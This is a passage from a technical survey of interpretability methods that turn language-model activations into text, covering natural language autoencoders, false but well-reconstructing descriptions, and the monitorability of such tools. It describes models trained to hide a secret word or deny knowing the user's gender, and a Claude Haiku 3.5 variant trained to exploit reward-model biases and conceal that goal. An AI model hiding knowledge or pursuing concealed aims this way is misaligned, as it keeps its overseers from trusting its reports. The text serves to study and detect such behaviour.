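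Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions do not keep improving in every respect. All their evaluations improved sharply during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, but then they diverged:

- The NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the target had learned to hide, and at naming a concept that the experimenters had added to its activations.
- They got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind the target's answer to a mathematics problem.
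- They made no further progress on the age of blog authors, or on whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

The reconstruction reward kept rising throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that content that helps reconstruction more may replace content that helps it little, even if the new content is less useful to a reader. People hope to find abstract properties of what the model is doing, such as its mathematical method, and a higher FVE can mean losing that content. Bazzani and Mossing also point out that the activations may lack some of the information.

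Bazzani and Mossing then tried to reduce the number of false claims by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vague. The description of the Korean event, which had named the wrong universities, now referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement". Counting false claims without also measuring vagueness would therefore favour descriptions with very little content. Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds worked better. Accuracy improved substantially, and a score for vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The only clear decline on the other evaluations was that the NLA became less sensitive to added concepts.

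### Fluent text from activation inversion

A different way of training a decoder avoids the bad prose. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write example texts instead of descriptions. This decoder receives an activation and writes a passage, which the unchanged target model then processes. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the original activation and the target's activations at the last 16 tokens of the passage. The target replaces the reconstructor, and because it isn't trained, it can't develop a private code with the decoder. Anyone with access to the target can also check an output by running the target on it.

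De Schamphelaere and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3.6-27B and compared it with an NLA for the same model, which had an FVE of about 0.75. They measured fluency by the probability of each text under another language model, Gemma-4-31B. The generated passages were slightly more probable than the source texts, while the NLA descriptions were far less fluent. A language model judge rated the generated passage at least as coherent as the source in 67% of pairs.

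The passages stayed fluent without a KL penalty. A likely reason is that text which puts the target in the state it reaches when reading ordinary prose tends to be ordinary prose itself. De Schamphelaere and colleagues caution that the model might still produce strange text that scores well, and that they have not tested how much training can be done before the writing gets worse.

The passages also matched the original activations more closely, with an average similarity of 0.80 for a single passage and 0.87 for the best of 64, compared with 0.64 to 0.74 for the NLA. This comparison puts the NLA at a disadvantage because its descriptions are meant as input for its own reconstructor, not as examples for the target.

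Fluency does not show that the method has extracted an idea. One source text, about breast milk, ends with "milk from different mothers contained", and the best-scoring passage ends with "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria". The passage is fluent and stays close to the subject, but it keeps "different mothers" and "contained" and changes the milk to guts. In all four examples that De Schamphelaere and colleagues print for English web text, the best passages include the last word of the source, even when it is only "In" or "Additionally". The reward encourages this because a passage needs to match the activation at just one token, and reusing the source's word there is an easy way to do that.

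The less fluent NLA was better at naming things the source text leaves unstated. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used 92 prompts in which the target must infer an intermediate fact, such as that the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair" is a bear. A language model judged whether eight outputs named the missing item. To correct for false positives, they subtracted how often the judge found the missing item of a different prompt. The corrected score was 0.71 for the NLA and 0.51 for the generated passages. The NLA's outputs were about four times as long, which gave it more chances to name the item. Either system could also have relied on text inversion.

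## Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

A natural language autoencoder learns what to write about during its warm start, when it trains on summaries written by a Claude model. If reinforcement learning then pushed the descriptions towards the truth, flaws in those summaries would hardly matter. In 2026, two researchers tested whether it does by changing Claude's instructions and training the rest of the system as usual.

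They ran Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, with 20,000 web documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. Their control, which used ordinary summaries, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version.

### Two experiments with Carthage

The researchers first added the same sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Nobody holds this view today, so if the trained verbaliser had kept the sentence, Claude would have made Qwen appear to have an opinion it almost certainly lacks. The verbaliser reliably added the sentence to its descriptions after the warm start, but stopped completely within the first 100 of the 780 steps of reinforcement learning.

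Descriptions in this system can have at most 150 tokens. A sentence that is the same in every description gives the reconstructor no information about which activation to rebuild, and it takes up space that other words could use.

In the second experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. One summary compared the structure of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 out of 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it (one was about Carthage College). The metaphors had some connection with the text, but plain wording gave the same information in fewer tokens.

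So reinforcement learning can remove material that doesn't help reconstruction, whether or not it is true. The first sentence was useless because it was the same in every description, and a true sentence repeated in every description would have been just as useless.

### A warm start with false summaries

In the third experiment, Claude had to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but false about them. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. But it correctly quoted the text's last word, "wheat", and it almost always got the ending right in other summaries too.

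| Measure | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start, from Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap in reconstruction, but the claims made by the system trained on false summaries remained almost entirely implausible. In the control, reinforcement learning made the descriptions less plausible.

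"Plausible" here means true of the source text. The researchers avoided "true" because they had no independent record of what Qwen was computing. They took 1,000 texts from outside the training data and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1. Claude gave partial credit generously, gave nonsense a 0 and skipped claims it couldn't check. Both false statements and garbled writing can therefore lower the score.

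A description with a low score can still be related to its text. One text about strength training breaks off at "with a manual exer". The control described it as "exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing", while the system trained on false summaries described a book about exercise programmes. Both descriptions matched the general subject and the fragment "exer" but got most of the rest wrong.

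The experiment covers one small model and a small dataset, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* used a different judge and reports similar figures for the NLAs that Anthropic released. The source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the checkable claims from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B, and about 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models seem to produce fewer false claims. The text supported 64% of the claims about themes from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, but that NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than the Qwen control.

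### The quoted final word

The researchers offer two hypotheses for why almost entirely false descriptions can give such good reconstructions. One is that most of the reconstruction quality comes from a few accurate fragments, above all the quotation of the final token.

This idea came from an earlier analysis of 40,000 descriptions by the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B. Nearly all of them had three parts, following the format of the warm start. The first gives the type of document, the second quotes and explains a nearby phrase, and the third discusses the final token. Deleting the first two parts together increased the reconstruction error only slightly, while deleting the third increased it much more.

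The same analysis found that activations at whole words were easier to reconstruct than those at spaces and punctuation marks. At a word such as "rhythmic", a model is probably processing something about rhythm, whatever the text, but a space could come almost anywhere, so it gives little indication of what the model is processing.

The researchers working on Qwen then trained an NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries. Its FVE was 0.67 after 540 steps. That paragraph often contains more than one word, since it can include the surrounding phrase and a prediction of what comes next. The verbaliser could have added other information during reinforcement learning. Still, the paragraphs on genre and context seem to have contributed very little to the control's 0.70.

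If this hypothesis is right, the high score comes largely from surface form. The description includes a copied word, and the reconstructor computes roughly the activation that this word usually produces. The activation could still represent the idea of the text. FVE counts every difference between activations, and an activation at "wheat" may differ greatly from one at "exer" regardless of what the two texts are about.

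A stricter score could compare the error with the average activation for the same final token, *h̄*ₜ, instead of the average for all tokens:

token-adjusted FVE = 1 − E[‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²] / E[‖*h* − *h̄*ₜ‖²]

Suppose the total variance is 1, knowing the final token reduces it to 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.3. The ordinary FVE would be 0.7, but the adjusted FVE would be 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 0.4. Only the adjusted FVE measures how much the description explains beyond what the final token does.

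A quick follow-up experiment was meant to make the verbaliser quote the last 64 tokens of the text. Given the real tokens, the reconstructor scored 0.81. But after the warm start, the verbaliser recovered them poorly, and the complete system scored only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, but the verbaliser invented passages instead of quoting the text. One source, a passage by Aristophanes about learning from enemies, ends with "it will be better for". The NLA kept the old-fashioned tone and the closing phrase but wrote about teaching young people friendship. In two other examples, about web developers and a diet, it kept the subject as well. The experimenter had little confidence in the exact results, but they show how different two descriptions can be and still allow about equally good reconstructions.

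*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a more systematic test of the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test's reconstruction score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. The unaltered descriptions scored 0.84.

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Masking function words, such as "of" | 85% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffling the words | 37% |
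| Masking content words | 4% |

The paper concludes that the score depends on the gist of the description. The results also fit the hypothesis about the final token, because masking content words hides many of the quoted final words, paraphrasing may leave quotations unchanged, and shuffling makes it hard to tell which word came last. The 85% is the best evidence for gist, because many final tokens are function words, and if the masking extended to quotations, reconstruction was still accurate without them.

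The paper also describes changing specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. That figure is a minimum because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a similar method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, the result is what we would expect if the reconstruction depended mostly on a small part of each description.

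### False claims that vary with the text

The other hypothesis is that the false claims are useful because they depend on the text in a regular way. If Claude tends to invent a Portuguese fishing village as the origin of textile crafts and a medieval monastery as the origin of recipes, the reconstructor can learn that a Portuguese fishing village indicates a text about textiles. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires another model's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers that the other model wrote.

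The training losses fit this account. During the warm start, the verbaliser learned to predict the false summaries almost as well as the ordinary ones (a loss of 1.43 versus 1.39). The researchers could not explain this. The falsehoods may have followed from the text nearly as regularly as the truths did, but much of the loss may also come from stock phrasing that both kinds of summary share.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* contains a short proof that no reconstruction score can rule out such a code. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ a rule that exchanges texts one for one, for example by swapping "recipe" and "textile" everywhere. If the verbaliser applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, then

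(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The small circle means "applied after". The two exchanges cancel out, so the reconstruction and its score stay exactly the same, while a person reading the description gets the wrong subject. This proves that a high score doesn't guarantee a true description, but not how often training produces such a code. The penalty for departing from the warm start discourages large changes of vocabulary.

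Training produces codes in small artificial systems. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes models trained on stories made from a template, so the true content is always known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the NLA wrote that she was at the market with a mirror. Changing "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction clearly worse, but changing the correct name "Mia" had almost no effect. False wording that affected reconstruction in this way appeared in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor relied on it far less but still relied on true claims, so the false wording was largely a convention between the two models trained together.

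It is less clear that this happens in NLAs for ordinary language models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test in which Gemma's reconstructor compared the Qwen NLA's descriptions with true and false accounts of a conversation. It did no worse than Qwen's own reconstructor. On the Gemma NLA's descriptions, the two reconstructors' results differed somewhat, so Gemma's NLA may have developed a few private conventions. Both NLAs had an ordinary warm start, so the same swap would be more revealing on the NLA that learned from false summaries.

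Under this hypothesis, the activation must hold at least some information about the source's content, or the false claims could not vary with it. The description would contain that information without copying the source or stating its meaning in readable English. Rewording tests would not detect such a code, because rewording preserves the claims that encode the information.

Both hypotheses may be partly right. The result from the last paragraph alone makes it more convincing that the first explains most of the score, especially since Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the ending correctly. Repeating the experiment with summaries that also misquote the final word would be a fairly simple way to separate the two hypotheses. If the FVE still approached 0.70, quotations in the warm start could not explain it, although the experimenters would have to check that the verbaliser had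 not learned to quote during reinforcement learning.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can single out the right activation without explaining it. They invent a description in which the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim identifies the state, while the second characterises it by describing what it does.

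If the first part of a description is enough for the reconstructor to recover the vector, deleting the second part doesn't change the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only if the new words change the reconstructed vector. All three versions could be equally good explanations by Anthropic's criterion, but only the original would accurately describe what the state does.

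A description can also be true without explaining how a model reached its answer. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may first represent Texas and then answer "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from the question to the answer. Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only "Texas" from either phrase, so both phrases score equally.

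The Qwen experiment with false summaries supports their main point. It also goes further than their example, in which the identifying part is true, because the descriptions led to good reconstructions even though nearly every claim they made about the text was false.

The Carthage experiments are evidence against the idea that an explanatory clause can remain in a description without contributing anything. With only 150 tokens, training should tend to remove such a clause, as it removed the sentence about Carthage. But this tendency may be weak for claims that differ from text to text, since the released Qwen NLA writes many specific claims that hardly affect the score. And if a clause remains because it helps, that shows only that its words move the vector in the right direction, as Šekrst and Geld point out.

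In all of these experiments, the judges compared descriptions with the source text, so they tested only the identifying part and not claims about what a state does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an experiment that comes closer to testing such claims. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then again without it, which showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect this influence from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. The NLA therefore left out a characterising claim that was true and could be read from the activation.

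The paper also separates two abilities that are easy to confuse. A language model read a description and chose between a true account of the conversation and eight false ones, each with one or two claims changed. To allow for clues in the accounts themselves, the test also used descriptions of other conversations. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the right description achieved:

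gain = (score − score with wrong description) / (1 − score with wrong description)

For Qwen, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.615, a gain of 0.055/0.44, or about 12% of the possible improvement. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. With the conversation itself instead of the description, it was 92% to 100%. When the task was to recognise which conversation an account came from, readers of Qwen's activations or descriptions gained 58% to 74%. The descriptions thus help readers identify a conversation much more than they help them judge which statements about it are true.

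*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports that descriptions became more specific to their texts during the first few hundred training steps, even as their false claims increased. The test uses pairs of similar texts that give different answers to one question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. A judge answers the question from a description alone. Over those steps, the advantage of using the right text's description instead of the similar text's rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats.

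However, most of that advantage came from the other text's description misleading the judge. Compared with no description, the right one helped by only 0.31 to 0.49 nats. The two texts also produce different activations, whereas the false accounts in the other test are rival descriptions of the same activation. An NLA's descriptions can distinguish Alice's sentence from Bob's fairly well and still be unreliable about everything else.

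Šekrst and Geld do not reject NLAs. They propose that descriptions list identifying and characterising claims separately, and that researchers test a sample of the characterising claims by changing the model's state, as Anthropic did in its case studies. They also propose using the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate for the others. This seems sensible, although claims about the text and claims about the model's reasoning may have quite different error rates.

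### Flow-NLA

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proposes changing the reward. A standard reconstructor returns one vector, so its best output is the average of all the activations that fit the description. A true statement that doesn't change this average therefore adds no reward, as in the earlier example with four activations.

Suppose that those activations come from four equally likely texts:

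| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Favourable film review | (1, 0) |
| Unfavourable film review | (−1, 0) |
| Favourable restaurant review | (0, 1) |
| Unfavourable restaurant review | (0, −1) |

The descriptions "film review" and "restaurant review" leave different pairs of activations possible, but both pairs average (0, 0), as do the activations possible without any description. NLAs compare vectors of length 1, for which the lowest possible expected loss is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average. This loss is 2 in all three cases.

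Flow-NLA replaces the single guess with denoising, in which the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 for each number, and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5). This copy is about equally close to the favourable film review and the favourable restaurant review. Without a description, the best estimate is (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "film review" rules out the restaurant reviews, so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01.

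The verbaliser's reward adds up the denoising errors over a range of noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ E[‖ε − ε̂‖²] dλ, for λ from −8 to 8

Here ε is the noise the system added, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. With very little noise, the activation can be recovered from the copy regardless of the description, and with almost pure noise only the average matters. About 96% of the variation in reward that ranked competing descriptions came from values of λ between −4 and 4. In the example with four activations, naming the right pair raises the expected reward by about 0.69 nats, the information in one yes-or-no answer.

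The researchers trained standard NLAs and Flow-NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. One judge compared the claims with the source, and another counted writing defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition. Each cell lists the standard NLA's result first and the Flow-NLA's second.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of the description they take up | Writing defects per description |
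|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 68.3% → 54.7% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 44.2% → 33.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 41.5% → 38.9% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful as the standard NLA's. Accuracy at classifying the source text and choosing its real continuation stayed within one percentage point. The score for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification changed more, ranging from a 4-point loss for Apertus to a 2.4-point gain for Gemma.

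The theory explains why Flow-NLA rewards more kinds of information, but not why it should produce fewer false claims. One possible reason is that the standard loss doesn't penalise guessing on average. If the verbaliser can detect only that the text is a film review, it might still write "favourable film review". If the reconstructor relies on that description, the loss is 0 when the guess is right and 4 when it is wrong. The average is 2, the same as for writing only "film review". A reward based on likelihood penalises confident mistakes more heavily. But this disadvantage would disappear if the reconstructor learned to ignore such guesses, so the explanation needs testing.

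Flow-NLA still doesn't directly reward truth. If its texts were swapped one-for-one, its reconstructor could undo the swap, as a standard one could, and the reward would stay the same. Between 61% and 73% of its checkable claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and all of these judgments were automated. The researchers also caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

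## Tests that copied words cannot pass

To rule out text inversion, some experimenters look for an answer that the system could not have copied. Their experiments exclude copying to different degrees:

| What the experimenters look for | Expected answer | Could the system have copied it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new ending for a couplet | "mouse" | Yes, from the edited description |
| A different response to a reward rule | An odd number | Not from the edit, which only turns "reward" into "penalty" |
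| A word that a model has learned to hide | For example, "moon" | Not from the prompt |
| A concept that a question implies | For example, "black hole" | No, but a reader could infer it from the question |

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

In the rabbit rhyme, the NLA's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation after "grab it" mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the model's choice of ending depended on what the description reported. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description of the activation at the line break. The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and they took the difference:

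Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

Much of what the two versions have in common, such as the claim that the text is a children's verse, should cancel out. They added the difference to the model's own activation *h*, at the line break only:

*h*′ = *h* + α × ‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

As with activation oracles, only the direction of the added vector matters. The new factor α sets its strength, so at 0.5 the added vector is half as long as *h*.

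At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, and one line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The target word doesn't rhyme with "grab it", which may explain some of these problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest other reasons: the plan may have more influence at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be inaccurate.

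There is some evidence that the layer matters. In Opus 4.6, replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original length, did not change the ending. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

None of this rules out the possibility that the vector just makes "mouse" and "house" more likely wherever it is added, since both words were in the edited description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for "mouse". A stricter test could describe the animal as a small rodent with a long tail, without naming it, and check whether the couplet still ended with "mouse".

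### Changing a reward into a penalty

In another experiment by the same researchers, the edit did not contain the answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but nearly always gave an even one, such as 42, when the formula was present. It never mentioned the reward, though the NLA descriptions did.

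Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions, changing, for example, "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized". They used the activation at the last character of the formula's closing tag, where the model strongly encoded the reward. They averaged the difference vectors from five descriptions and added the result only at that position, then repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. The vector had a larger effect than a random one, and every answer was still a number.

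If the vector only promoted words from the edit, the model should have become more likely to write "penalty", but that would not explain why it chose, for example, 37 instead of 42. "Even" occurs in both versions of the description, so its contribution should mostly cancel out. The change in behaviour seems to depend on the connection between the reward and the choice of number, which a list of copied words would not include.

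However, the vector may have cancelled the reward without introducing a penalty. The model already gave odd numbers without a reward formula, so weakening the formula's influence would have the same result as reversing it. A random vector is a poor control for this because it is unlikely to point away from "reward". Having the user ask for any number at all would help, because a penalty on even numbers should then raise the share of odd numbers above its usual level, while a cancelled reward should not.

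The setting is also fragile, because whether Opus 4.6 gave odd or even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, the size of the reward and even tiny numerical differences in the computation. The experiment apparently cannot be replicated through Anthropic's public interface. The comparison with a random vector shows that not every disturbance had the same effect, but one fragile prompt gives only limited support for a general claim.

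Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the situation that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state would then still affect the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output. This objection matters a good deal to the question of what the model believes, but less to the question of wording and meaning, because a vector that works like an instruction still has to carry the instruction's content.

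However, the reconstructor might have supplied that content by turning the word "penalized" into a useful direction, regardless of what the original activation held. *VERS* (2026) leaves the same question open for a similar method. The experimenters took descriptions predicting that a model was about to check its work, rewrote them to predict that the solution would continue, and steered with the difference. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, this cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points. But they did not test generic hand-written texts without the verbaliser's descriptions, so the edit may have worked without any information from the activation.

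*VERS* also shows that a vector's effect doesn't always follow from the words used to make it. Steering in the opposite direction added paragraphs of doubt to the reasoning, but a direction built from an edit that mentioned doubt did not.

### Models that hide a word

A more direct way to rule out copying is to ask for something the target has learned but the text does not contain. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced Taboo models, which, like the models Bersia and Gaintseva studied, hint at a secret word. Taboo models rarely reveal the word even when a user demands it, and they do not confirm a correct guess.

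A separate language model that read only the hints scored between 54.5% and 95.0% at guessing the word, depending on the measure, so a verbaliser that recovered the hints from the activations could guess it the same way. To rule this out, the activations have to come from text that precedes any hint.

Karvonen and colleagues did this in December 2025 with 20 Taboo models, each with a secret word such as "gold" or "cloud". They took activations from the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and asked their oracle for the secret word. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, which had not learned any secret word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. If all 20 words were different, always giving the same word would be right at most 5% of the time.

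It is less clear how much of the prompt the oracle needed. In the main text, the oracle receives the activations from every position, but according to an appendix, a single activation from the token that opens the model's reply worked best for this task. Many positions may carry little information about the secret word and make it harder for the oracle to use those that carry more.

Another of their tests used models that had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle identified the gender with 97% accuracy from the activations of the whole prompt, and with 99.5% accuracy from those of the last ten tokens. With two possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time.

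Their third test is less convincing evidence against text inversion, because an oracle that recovered the prompt could in principle have decoded the answer from it. The prompt contained a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which anyone who has the encoded text can decode. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals.

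### One prompt and three secret words

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (September 2026), Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues compared models that had read identical text. They took the four open models for which Anthropic had released NLAs and trained three copies of each to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then described the twelve models' activations with the released verbalisers. They did not retrain the verbalisers, so nothing in the verbalisers' training indicated which word a copy was hiding.

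The verbaliser wrote a description at every position of 384 transcripts. The table gives the percentage of positions whose description named the model's own secret word, or one of the two words belonging to the other copies. The shared prompt is the text that was identical for all three copies of a model.

| Original model | Own word, all positions | Another copy's word, all positions | Own word, shared prompt | Another copy's word, shared prompt |
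|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8 | 0.2 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8 | 0.02 | 25.3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3 | 0.2 | 13.5 | 0.3 |

The secret word appeared in only 3 of the 384 transcripts. The transcripts include the models' replies, which contain hints, so the figures for all positions don't fully rule out guessing. The figures for the shared prompt do rule it out, because none of the prompts contained a secret word and activations there cannot depend on a later reply. Perfect recovery of the prompt would give the same text for all three copies, so text inversion can't explain why the descriptions named different words.

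At the same position in one prompt, the description for the "moon" model mentioned "opposite of the sun", while the description for the "ship" model referred to word associations for "ship". The prompt asked only for a single-word answer to a question about the secret word. The verbaliser also invented quiz material about the moon and presented it as part of the text. Here the particular item is right but the claims around it are wrong, unlike with Rep2Text, which tended to get only the kind of item right.

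The descriptions did not name the secret word at most positions, so the method is not very sensitive. A word's absence from a description is also weak evidence that the representation lacks it, as Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles showed. Comparing how often the descriptions name a model's own secret word with how often they name other models' words is much more informative than the low overall rate.

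The activation may still hold a word rather than an idea. Training a model to hint at the moon might leave a trace that makes the word "moon" slightly more likely everywhere, including in the verbaliser's description. The verbaliser could then add "celestial body" and "opposite of the sun" from its own training. The hinting model must connect the word with its meaning somewhere to give useful hints, but the activation passed to the verbaliser might contain only the word. The experiment therefore rules out copying from the prompt, but doesn't show how abstract the recovered content is.

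Another way to reduce the influence of the prompt is to subtract it. If the fine-tuned and original models read the same text *x*, the difference between their activations is

*d* = *h*(fine-tuned model, *x*) − *h*(original model, *x*)

Subtracting one model's activations from another's removes whatever both models encode in the same way. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to these differences and recovered the secret word for most of their Taboo models. Training the NLAs further on differences improved the results for models not used in that training.

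Karvonen and colleagues had also used differences, in models fine-tuned on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The prompt was a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, which is unrelated to any of these subjects. A language model acting as an auditor read the oracle's descriptions and tried to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. It averaged 2 out of 5, the score for roughly naming the subject. An earlier method based on differences did equally well, and both slightly outperformed auditors that could only talk to the models. The auditor with the oracle's descriptions could also talk to the models, so its score can't be credited to the descriptions alone.

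### When the verbaliser may know the secret

It matters that the verbalisers in the Taboo experiments came from models without the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The training data for this version included documents about an invented Oxford study of those biases. The NLA descriptions sometimes named the study, even when the prompt was a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?"

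Neither the prompts nor the texts used to train the NLA mentioned the study. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it had already learned about the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and see the result as NLA training drawing out what the model had learned. That is useful to an auditor looking for a hidden aim, but it is weaker evidence about a particular activation, because the verbaliser could have named the study from memory. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku would show how often it names the study from memory.

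The researchers also found a case without a planted secret. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions named that language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian example, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

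This led them to a fault in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not. The discovery makes it more credible that the descriptions picked up something real. But it is weaker evidence against copying than the Taboo experiment, because the text of each transcript may have contained subtler clues to the language.

### Concepts that a question leaves unstated

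The models in the Taboo experiments learned their secrets in special training. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (August 2026), Gong, Huang and Wang looked for concepts that an ordinary model needs to answer a question. In one prompt, the model has to name the boundary around "an object that has gravity strong enough to trap light". To answer "event horizon", it may first have to identify the object as a black hole. They wrote 2,400 such prompts, none of which contained the name of the intermediate concept, and tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

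Their method, Concept Lens, works in two stages:

1. An existing tool lists single tokens that the activation seems to favour, such as "black". The language model then reads the prompt and completes these tokens into candidate concepts, such as "black hole".
2. The method computes a vector for each candidate and ranks the candidates, together with every token in the vocabulary, by how closely their directions match the original activation.

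To compute a candidate's vector, the model reads a request to remember the concept, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The vector combines the activations in that sentence:

*v*(C) = Σₜ *w*ₜ × (*h*ₜ(C) − μₜ)

Here *h*ₜ(C) is the activation at position *t* after the model has read concept C, μₜ is the usual activation at that position, and the weights *w*ₜ sum to 1. The sentence about Paris is always the same, so what remains after subtracting μₜ should come mainly from the concept.

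These vectors depend little on how a word is split into tokens. Gong and colleagues split words such as "airport" into two tokens, "air" and "port", and computed vectors from the split versions. In 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, the closest of 500 reference directions was the one for the original word. Averaging the directions of the two parts matched the original word at most 66.8% of the time.

Concept Lens placed the intermediate concept among its top ten for 36.6% of prompts with one version of the first-stage tool and 54.5% with another. A method with a fixed list of concepts did so for 21.7%, partly because its list contained only about a quarter of the right answers.

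These rates alone don't show that the activation held the concept. The model that proposes candidates is given the prompt, so it could infer "black hole" without the activation. When Gong and colleagues had it propose concepts without information from the activation, its candidates included the right one for 43% to 71% of prompts.

A mismatched-vector control tests the second stage separately. Gong and colleagues paired prompts that asked for the same kind of fact about different concepts, and pooled the candidates for both. For each prompt, they scored the pooled candidates with either its own activation or its partner's. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the right concept ranked in the top ten of the whole vocabulary.

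| Model | Own activation | Partner's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1 | 0.7 |
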